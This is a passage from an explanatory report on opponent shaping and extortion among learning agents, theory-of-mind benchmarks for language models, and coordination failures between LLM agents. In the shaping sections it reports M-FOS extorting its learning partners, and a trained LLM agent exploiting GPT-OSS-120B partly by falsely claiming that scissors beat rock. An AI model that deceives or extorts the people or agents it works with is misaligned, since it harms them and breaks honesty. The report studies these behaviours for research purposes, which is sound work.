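Simple rules also fail when conditions change. Waymo's simple rule of asking for help when in doubt worked until hundreds of cars followed it at once. Instructions for a blackout don't help when cars stop for other reasons. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July, Waymo's cars ran out of charge while idling in holiday traffic and blocked streets for hours. In November, the company suspended service in the city again after several cars caused jams on flooded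 streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

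## Learning agents that anticipate each other's learning

The leader-follower car in Sagheb's experiment predicted drivers' next reactions, but not that they would learn to get around it. Software agents that train alongside one another also fail to anticipate each other's learning, and they can settle into habits that leave them all worse off. Some researchers have therefore built agents that predict how a partner will learn and choose their own behaviour partly for its effect on that learning. They call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a potential ally.

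### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs:

| A player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Player defects | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and get −2, when both could have had −1 by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it.

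Repeating the game lets players react to earlier rounds. A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Anyone who defects against this strategy gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next.

Ordinary learners rarely discover this, and a simplified version of the game shows why. B cooperates with probability y in every round. A cooperates with probability x if B cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. A therefore cooperates in a share xy of the rounds, and the average payoffs are:

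V_A = −2 − xy + 2y

V_B = −2 − y + 2xy

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff and treats its partner's policy as fixed. A's payoff changes at a rate of −y as x rises, so A loses by reciprocating. B's payoff changes at a rate of 2x − 1 as y rises, so B gains by cooperating only if x is above one half. If x starts at 0.4 and y at 0.5, both rates are negative. As A reciprocates less, B loses more by cooperating, and eventually neither cooperates. This could happen even if each knew the other's current policy exactly, because neither accounts for the other changing it.

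### One step of opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, evaluates an agent's policy against the policy its partner will have after the partner's next learning step. For A, the change in x is:

Δx = δ × ∂V_A/∂x + δη × ∂V_A/∂y × ∂²V_B/∂x∂y

A's learning step has size δ, and A expects B to take a step of size η. The first term is ordinary learning. The second, the shaping term, multiplies how much A would gain if B cooperated more (∂V_A/∂y) by how much a change in x would alter B's incentive to cooperate (∂²V_B/∂x∂y).

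At x = 0.4 and y = 0.5, these two quantities are 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and 2. If δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the ordinary term is −0.05 and the shaping term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.6 × 2 = 0.16. So x rises to 0.51, whereas ordinary learning would have lowered it to 0.35. B's incentive to cooperate rises from −0.2 to +0.02, so B starts to cooperate more. But if A expected B to learn only a fifth as fast, the shaping term would shrink to 0.032 and x would fall.

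In the full experiment, each agent learned five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81.0% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for ordinary learners. An agent that always defects also matches tit-for-tat whenever its partner has just defected, so a match is not always a sign of cooperation. If a fifth of ordinary pairs had cooperated, ordinary learners would have averaged about −1.8, not −1.98.

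These agents could read each other's policies and calculate the effect of any change exactly. When they had to estimate the effects from samples of play, the tit-for-tat figure fell to 66.4%. Foerster and colleagues also tested a game where two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read their partner's policy, but about 60% when they had to infer it from behaviour.

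### Extortion

Reciprocity also has an exploitative form. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortioner uses this relation to gain more than 1 whenever the partner gains 1. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* calls the ratio between these gains χ.

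In the simplified game, A is an extortioner when x is between 1/2 and 1. Compared with the −2 that each gets from mutual defection, A gains (2 − x)y and B gains (2x − 1)y. If x is 5/7, A gains three times as much as B, so χ is 3. B's best response is still to cooperate every time, which gives B about −1.57 and A about −0.71. If x is 1, A plays tit-for-tat and both gain equally.

People sometimes give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human players eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate computer strategies as with generous ones. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer.

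A fixed extortion strategy cannot push a partner below −2, because the partner can always defect. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, got past this limit with an agent called M-FOS. It treats each complete repeated game as one move in a longer game, and it learns by trial and error which policy to use next as its partner keeps learning. It needs no formula for the partner's learning rule. The table gives average payoffs per round, using the better of two training methods for M-FOS:

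| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA takes advantage of an ordinary learner, but leaves it better off than another ordinary learner would. M-FOS leaves the ordinary learner worse off than if both had always defected. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between extortion and defection faster than the learner can adjust.

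M-FOS exploited LOLA with only one of the two training methods. With the other, both agents got close to the cooperative payoff, so a shaper does not always find the exploit. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues first trained them against ordinary learners and then gradually switched them to playing each other.

An agent that anticipates its partner wrongly can do worse than one that doesn't anticipate it at all. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged about 0, whereas pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Each LOLA agent treats the other as an ordinary learner that it can pressure into swerving, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. Schmerling's corridor robots made a similar but milder mistake when each expected the other to keep going straight.

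### Shaping between language models

LOLA's calculations become impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a cheaper method and proved that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. It uses each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turns out for an agent than its average in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term:

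weight = own advantage + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage

Older advantages count for less, and βγ sets the strength of the added term. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = +1, and training makes cooperation more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −3, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help partners when things have gone well for it and to stop when they have not.

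In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several families of language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models cooperated to some extent at the start but gradually came to defect. When trained with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.96 points a round. Without that term, it averaged 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

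Piche and colleagues also designed a game in which two players exchange messages before dividing ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other. The players do best in the long run if they reveal their hands honestly and let whoever values the coins more take them all. Models trained in the ordinary way revealed their hands honestly but then claimed every coin, even when the messages had shown that the other player valued the coins more.

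Models trained to maximise both players' total reward averaged 49.9 a round with each other, close to the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy models, which averaged 50.6. The Advantage Alignment models averaged 41.6 with each other and lost narrowly to greedy models, 26.2 to 30.0. They also took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators, 44.9 to 37.1.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed partners. An agent paired with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Agents learned to cooperate when the partner was an Advantage Alignment model. The results are encouraging for reciprocity, but two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy behavior, and the method failed on a model from another family.

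In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the model-free approach to a language model with 2 billion parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, their shaper averaged 3.96 points a round against an ordinary learner, which averaged 0.10. Two ordinary learners playing each other averaged 1.00 each. Without the shaping method, giving an agent a fuller record of past play was not enough to produce this exploitation.

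Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. All runs ended in cooperation, and the partner's average rose to 2.86. As with the shell-game robot, what the designers rewarded determined whether the shaper's influence helped or harmed its partner. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs did not work, because the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected. An agent may therefore need to protect its own interests to keep others cooperating.

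### Learning about the partner during the game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent approach, which trains agents without a special shaping formula. Before each move, the agents take in the whole history so far of a 100-round game. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against simple agents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. They were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from its moves.

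The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if Weis and colleagues told them who their partner was or removed the simple agents. To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages. An agent trained only against simple partners learned to identify a partner's strategy and adjust to it within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting this adaptability. When two such extortioners then trained together, they pushed each other into cooperating.

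*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) had already found this path from extortion to cooperation with a more complicated method. It also found that cooperation emerged in groups that mixed ordinary learners with shapers, but not in groups of shapers alone. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which already adapt within a conversation and train on varied material, could learn to cooperate in the same way. Their evidence, however, comes from small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma.

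Their agents come closest to theory of mind, since they infer a partner's strategy and act on that inference. But the game doesn't require them to consider what the partner believes. LOLA models its partner as having a payoff function and a learning rule, while M-FOS needs neither. All of these are response models in which the predicted response includes a change in the partner's habits.

A programmer could also write tit-for-tat directly, which requires remembering only the other agent's last move and doesn't require prediction. Piche and colleagues tested something close to this by prompting a language model to reciprocate, without training it further. The prompt worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in their games about dividing items. Tit-for-tat is simple only when an agent can easily tell what counts as cooperation.

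### More than two players

Reciprocity gets weaker as a group grows. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2, and that one member of a group of five cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round. Each of the other four can raise that member's chance of cooperating by only a quarter. They would lose 1 point by cooperating and gain an average of 0.5 in return, so they have no reason to cooperate. Counting only immediate reactions, a player gains by cooperating only if at least three of the other four reciprocate in this way.

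*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping in games with three to five players. Shaping usually led to higher total payoffs than ordinary learning, but the advantage shrank as the number of players grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Payoffs fell when most players were shapers, because the shapers exploited the remaining ordinary learners too heavily. Shaping also had trouble in games that reward cooperation only if most players take part.

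Advantage Alignment has done better in larger groups. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. They first made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective, to turn the simulation into a social dilemma. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten, whereas agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did poorly in groups of more than four.

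However, all the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors another, and training used information about everyone's rewards. Separate firms could not count on sharing parameters or having that information. Duque and colleagues also attribute part of the success to an estimation error early in training. The error makes agents' past results look better than expected, which strengthens the incentive to help others independently of any anticipation.

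Retaliation can cause a cascade even between two players. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other indefinitely and average −1.5 instead of −1. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes a generous version of tit-for-tat that stops such cascades by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If each player forgives a third of defections, an accident leads to two retaliations on average. The players need only a fixed probability of forgiving, not a model of why their partner defected.

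Harm that passes along a line of agents is harder for a shaper to foresee. LOLA's formula extends to any number of partners, but it accounts for only one learning step ahead. If A interacts only with B, and B also interacts with C, then C's next learning step depends on B's current policy, which A cannot change before that step. A would account for its effect on B but miss how B's new behaviour later affects C's learning. M-FOS trains over many of its partners' learning steps, so it could in principle learn to account for such delayed effects, but Lu and colleagues tested it only in pairs.

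## What language models can do on theory-of-mind tests

A language model often has to predict what a person will do from a few sentences about her, without the record of past moves that the learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma could study. Researchers mostly test this ability with short stories adapted from child psychology, and they have argued about the results since models first scored well.

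### False beliefs on a grid and on paper

In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built what they called a machine theory of mind, which used no language. They trained a neural network to predict what simple agents would do next from how they moved around a grid. Unlike the model by Baker and colleagues, it had no built-in planner to run backwards. In one test, an object moved while the agent could not see it, and the network correctly predicted that the agent would carry on as if nothing had changed, which is also the right answer about Maxi. But the network had trained on many agents that reacted only to what was in view, so it may have learned this pattern without representing the agents' beliefs.

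In a study published in 2024, Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 written false-belief tasks. Each task had a story about a false belief, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Because one wrong answer failed the whole task, a model would have to get about 82% of the stories right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 96% to solve 75%, if its errors were independent.

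Kosinski had circulated an early version in 2023, and Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories. In one standard item, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. She can't see inside, so she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. The benchmark *ToMBench* (2024) describes this kind of failure as a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's body language. *FANToM* (2023) summarized the early studies as showing that models fell short of people and reasoned unreliably about minds, although worked examples and prompts to think step by step improved their answers.

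James Strachan and colleagues then compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people in 2024 on a wider set of tests, including false beliefs, irony, indirect requests and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 did about as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests but worse on faux pas. Cuzzolin notes that faux pas was the only test where LLaMA2 outperformed humans. Follow-up tests showed that both faux pas results were misleading. LLaMA2 seemed to be biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, which is correct in every faux pas story. GPT-4 had mostly not given a definite answer, although it could pick the likelier answer when asked to.

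A simple program can also track characters' beliefs for a language model. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a story in which Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a box. When asked in May 2023 where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, both GPT-3 and ChatGPT incorrectly answered that he would expect her to look in the box. Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that keeps a separate record of the scene for each character, and another for what each character thinks each of the others believes. After every sentence, it updates only the records of those who were present. Alice has left when the celery moves, so her record stays the same, and so does Bob's record of what she believes. The program then gives the language model the sentences in Bob's record of Alice's beliefs, along with a question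 about where the celery is.

This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, a large set of such stories, from 54% to 92%. In these stories, second-order theory of mind amounts to little more than tracking who was in the room.

Sclar and colleagues also found faults in ToMi's answer key. In one story, Ethan goes to the kitchen, then Oliver, who is in the front yard, moves an object out of a basket. According to the key, Ethan thinks it is still in the basket. 80% of people's answers agreed with the key when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20% did when it was an apple moved to a pantry. Presumably, people assumed the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen the apple arrive. A model that failed the apple version may therefore have reasoned as most people do.

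### Stating what someone knows and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested applied theory of mind with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the supermarket cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. Each story comes with three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because the can is closed.
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know about it.
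3. Mary paid. Was that reasonable? It was, for the same reason.

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might give away that the question is about someone's mind. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Gu and colleagues have updated the paper to cover 21 models, up to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

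| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Llama 3.1 405B got the third question wrong nine times out of ten. Random answers would be wrong only about half the time, so the model was consistently judging people as if they knew what the reader knows. The child who points to the green cupboard makes the same mistake, but would probably also get the first question wrong. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 scored well below o1-preview on both applied questions.

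The third question is somewhat ambiguous. A model might take "reasonable" to mean a good idea given all the facts, which would make buying mouldy chips unreasonable. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so most people evidently don't read it that way. The second question isn't ambiguous in this way, so GPT-5's 64.4% on it is more worrying than its 40.0% on the third.

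Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In another story, Emily carries a heavy toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. He will probably offer to help. GPT-4o instead predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control, even when prompted to think step by step. Its reasoning mentioned that the snake was hidden, but then described what the neighbour would do if he knew or suspected it was there, without addressing whether he did.

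With this prompt, GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 62.8%, while Llama's slipped from 58.2% to 57.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Repeating the model's own answer to the first question before asking the second did help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. The reminder only repeated what the model had already worked out, so the model had been failing to use that information.

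These errors matter for safety because a model that wrongly predicts the neighbour will stay away has no reason to warn him.

Models make this mistake more often with some subjects than others. Gu and colleagues found that models predicted behaviour much better in stories about healthcare products whose claims the buyer could not check. They suggest that safety training makes models more careful about health. Judgements were better, though still poor, in stories about misleading containers, which resemble a classic test with a Smarties tube. Language models wrote the original 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators approved in every respect. The human checks make the answers trustworthy, but using models to write the stories favours situations that models readily produce.

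### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Predicting that a neighbour will offer help doesn't require a model to choose its own action. A model could predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock and still lose by playing scissors. Riemer and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that existing benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They had language models play simple games against very simple partners and found that models could adapt badly to a partner they predicted well.

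They also found the reverse. A player can win without predicting its opponent's moves. For example, a player that repeats any move that has just won will soon settle on paper against an opponent who always plays rock.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) replaced story questions with a game based on epistemic Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. "Epistemic" means that what stands out depends on who knows what. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

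| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can allow for that |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

Each player also knows what the other knows about them. In the second version, the surgeon should pick "scalpel" partly because she knows the tailor knows her profession and will adjust. The tailor's reasoning is first order if he considers only what she knows about him, and second order if he also considers that she expects him to adjust.

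Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Google's frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two versions. Most of the others did so only 20–30% of the time in the second. Random choices would produce the expected match about 6% of the time, so these models beat chance but were unreliable. The mistake was usually the tailor's, who picked "fabric" or "stitches" without accounting for what the surgeon didn't know.

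The third version was the hardest. Most models almost always failed with ordinary prompts and succeeded in 10–30% of games when told to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. The most common mistake was to choose the word that fitted the player's own profession. In many lost games, the players correctly described in their written reasoning what each side knew but still chose different words. SimpleToM found the same gap between inference and use.

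These results are tentative. Each model played only ten games for each combination of version and prompt, so 20% means two games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the professions and word lists, so its own associations may have matched the expected answers unusually well. It later classified the models' reasoning too. Rocca and colleagues call the study a pilot, acknowledge that they have not formally checked the word associations, and have no results for people.

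The expected answers are also debatable. A clever tailor who doesn't know his partner's profession might notice "scalpel" on the list, guess that she is a surgeon, and pick "stitches". A surgeon could reason the same way from "fabric". They would match on "stitches", but Rocca and colleagues would count this as an accidental success. Two copies of one model might also match because each assumes that the other will do what it would do, which is the easiest form of simulation theory.

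### Mental World Modeling

In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tried to improve predictions by making a model describe people's minds before it answers. A world model represents its surroundings and predicts how they will change. Fei and Zhao object that most world models represent only physical things. If someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away, such a model can track the mug but can't predict where she will look for it.

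Their pipeline needs no extra training and works in six steps:

1. It lists the physical facts of the scene and everyone's beliefs, goals, emotions and relationships.
2. It works out what the person in question can see, hear, remember or infer.
3. It separates each possible action into a physical act and its meaning.
4. It predicts how each action would change the physical scene and people's states of mind.
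5. It scores each result on whether the person would choose that action, whether it is physically possible, and whether it is socially appropriate.
6. A fixed rule picks the action with the highest score.

For example, Alice says "Don't worry" while sliding a newspaper over a folder. Physically, the newspaper now covers the folder. But Bob may feel reassured, become suspicious or not notice, and what he does next depends on which it is.

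Fei and Zhao tested this on 448 scenes: 320 in text, 100 as image sequences and 28 as videos with sound. The model had to choose a person's most likely next action from six options. The results are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong choices and missed right ones. Because each scene has one right answer, the scores are close to the percentage of correct answers. People scored 98.5.

| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
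|---|---|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| Majority of six step-by-step answers | 77.9 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Free notes on the scene, then an answer | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Structured notes on the scene and people's minds | 82.6 | 87.5 | 84.9 |
| Full pipeline | 87.9 | 90.7 | 90.1 |

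Ordinary step-by-step reasoning accounts for 11.3 points of the 24.6-point rise from 63.3 to 87.9. The majority vote over six attempts is a fairer comparison, and the pipeline beats it by 10 points. Fei and Zhao take this as evidence that the gain doesn't come from extra computation. However, six attempts may use less computation than the pipeline, which predicts a physical and a mental outcome for each of six options on top of its other steps.

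Removing the mental part of the pipeline lowered the average to 75.8, so describing people's minds helped. Removing the physical part lowered it further, to 71.4. Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental modelling is "necessary" for predicting human decisions, which is too strong. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 80.1 without the mental part, and a model can consider someone's beliefs in its ordinary reasoning without a separate step.

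Fei and Zhao also report that the pipeline helped most in scenes that depend most on hidden states of mind. Compared with direct answers, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 26.4 points on interpersonal scenes and 14.0 on scenes about objects and resources. Compared with the majority vote, the gains were closer together, at 7.7 points on interpersonal scenes, 7.5 on spatial ones, 7.4 on those about risks and norms, and 5.8 on those about objects. Most of the extra gain on interpersonal scenes came from thinking before answering.

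The pipeline is a poor tool for foreseeing harm because its fifth step gives no value to any option that would be unsafe or illegal. This rule makes sense when a system is choosing its own action, but here it is predicting someone else's. If an insulted man is about to throw a punch, the pipeline would rule out the punch because it is wrong. An agent that is predicting whether its message would provoke violence should drop this rule from its predictions and keep it for its own choices. The same applies to the score for social appropriateness, since people often behave inappropriately.

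The scenes are also invented, so the right answer is what the annotators agreed a character would do rather than what a real person did. The human score of 98.5% shows that people interpret the scenes alike, but not that they could predict real people's behaviour as accurately.

### What a high score is worth

The training data of language models includes many stories about hidden marbles and chocolate, and the models may have learned the answers from them. This contamination usually raises scores, but it can lower them when a test departs from the familiar version, as Ullman's transparent-bag test does. Rocca and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by dropping the story format. They suspect that earlier high scores came partly from models matching familiar plots.

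Shortcuts can raise scores even on new items. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a test by Sean Trott and colleagues that guards against some of them. Each of the test's 192 passages describes an object moving from one place to another and mentions both places twice, in varying order, so a model can't do well just by choosing the place mentioned last. A character sees the move in only half of the passages. The researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two places rather than asking it for an answer. However, the passages come from only 12 templates, so a shortcut that works on one template may work on all 16 passages made from it.

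Fei and Zhao tested for shortcuts by hiding the story and showing models only the answer options. The models scored about 31, compared with about 17 for random guessing. Some wrong options are therefore implausible whatever the story, but ruling them out is not enough to score 88.

Adrian de Wynter raises a more basic objection after finding that many papers assume the human-like trait they set out to test. Passing a false-belief test is evidence that children can attribute beliefs because of what psychologists know about children, including that they haven't read thousands of versions of the test. A paper that describes a model's correct answer as "theory of mind" may be assuming that interpretation without testing it. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a wrong answer that would reveal a missing concept in a child might come from an odd prompt or a refusal to commit in a model.

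A common reply is that if a model reliably predicts that Mary will buy the chips, an agent can rely on the prediction whether or not anything in the model resembles a human belief. Such a model is a good response model, which is all the examples of cascading harm required. This answers de Wynter well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about shortcuts. A shortcut works only while the situation resembles the ones where the model learned it, and the agent may not be able to tell when that stops. Ullman's change to the bag would have misled anyone who used GPT-3.5's predictions, regardless of what they thought about machine minds.

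Broader tests should make shortcuts harder to find. *CogToM* (2026) draws on many kinds of psychological test, including stories in which two people contribute to a bad outcome with different intentions. Telling an accomplice from a bystander matters more for moral judgement than predicting where someone will look for a marble. Cuzzolin also cites work that criticises existing benchmarks for ignoring how mental states change over time. This is a serious gap for agents that meet the same people repeatedly, such as Sagheb's car, which drivers learned to get around.

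### Foreseeing reactions to one's own act

Suppose a language-model agent moves a meeting from three o'clock to two and tells nobody. To keep Priya, one of the participants, from arriving late, it has to infer that she doesn't know about the change, predict that she will arrive at three, and act on that prediction by telling her. The models in SimpleToM were good at the inference but often failed at the prediction. The games suggest that some models also fail to act on a prediction when they get it right.

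The first two steps are harder in one respect when the agent itself has acted, because it always knows what it has just done and why, and the other people often don't. Models taking these tests commonly treat private knowledge as if everyone had it and choose from their own point of view. An agent that makes these errors will expect Priya at two and see nothing to fix. Fei and Zhao's results also suggest that better predictions would help most in working out how each action would change the scene. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the correct account of those changes raised its score from 90.7 to 94.2, more than correcting any other single step.

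Some tested abilities matter less here. The agent doesn't need to recognise irony, or to judge whether Priya was reasonable to arrive late, although that judgement would help it treat her fairly afterwards. It does need second-order reasoning, which means considering what her colleagues believe about her beliefs, if it is to predict their reactions. If they think she knew about the change, they may take her absence as an insult and cancel the project.

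Small errors add up along such a chain. If an agent predicts each reaction correctly 63% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three in a row right about 25% of the time. At 88% accuracy, it gets all three right about 68% of the time, and at 98.5%, about 96%. The three accuracies are scores from Fei and Zhao's scenes, and a real agent might do better or worse.

An easier way to protect Priya is for the agent to consider who knows about its action when it predicts what they will do. A reminder to do this helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet a lot. The agent could also notify everyone on the invitation whenever it changes a meeting, which requires no prediction. But that wouldn't reach someone who isn't on the invitation, such as a client Priya has arranged to have join her at three. To protect the client, the agent would have to ask Priya or work out that someone else may be relying on the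 old time.

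## Language-model agents that must coordinate with a partner

Two agents that want the same result can still get in each other's way if neither knows what the other is about to do. Two cooks may reach for the only pan at once, for example, and caring more about each other wouldn't prevent it. Researchers have found that adding theory of mind to language-model agents sometimes makes them worse at cooperative tasks, even though it should help them predict what their partner will do.

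Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, trace many coordination failures to a mismatch in how deeply the partners reason. They describe this depth in orders of theory of mind, which work much like the levels in level-k reasoning. A zero-order agent treats its partner as part of the environment and responds only to the current situation, while an agent of any higher order assumes that its partner reasons one order below it.

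### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in the north lane of a two-lane corridor. They can pass only if exactly one of them changes lanes. A zero-order robot sees something in its way and moves to the south lane. A first-order robot expects the other to move, so it stays. A second-order robot expects the other to stay, so it moves.

If both robots are first-order, each waits for the other to move and neither does. Either could pass by reasoning one step less. One of them could also pass by reasoning one step further, but if both do, they both move to the south lane and meet again there.

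| | Other is zero-order (moves) | Other is first-order (stays) | Other is second-order (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (moves) | Blocked | Pass | Blocked |
| First-order (stays) | Pass | Blocked | Pass |
| Second-order (moves) | Blocked | Pass | Blocked |

Mu and colleagues call two orders aligned when they differ by one. With only two lanes, any odd difference would do. The robots in Schmerling's "dance", which both turned aside, behaved like two zero-order agents in this scheme. (They counted as level-1 players earlier because a level-0 robot ignores the other one altogether.)

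### Matched and mismatched partners

Mu and colleagues tested a game with the same structure as the corridor. Two agents each choose A or B without communicating, and both get 5 points if their choices differ. They start from a failed round and play 15 more, so the maximum score is 75. Each agent was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that used a fixed order of theory of mind to predict its partner's action, then chose its own. The other tasks were two grids in which the agents had to get past each other to reach their goals, and Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in a cramped kitchen. The table gives the range of averages over 30 runs for each pair, and unfinished runs count as taking the maximum number of steps.

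| Task | Matched orders | Mismatched orders |
|---|---|---|
| Choice game, seeing the partner's last choice (points) | 75 | 0 |
| Choice game, seeing a count of past choices (points) | 75 | 0–22 |
| Roomier grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

Two zero-order cooks never delivered the soup within the limit. A zero-order cook with a first-order partner needed about 44 steps, but two first-order cooks averaged 96. Theory of mind therefore helped a lot when only one cook had it, but very little when both did. A second-order cook with a first-order partner took 49 to 51 steps, which was no better than the pair with one first-order and one zero-order cook.

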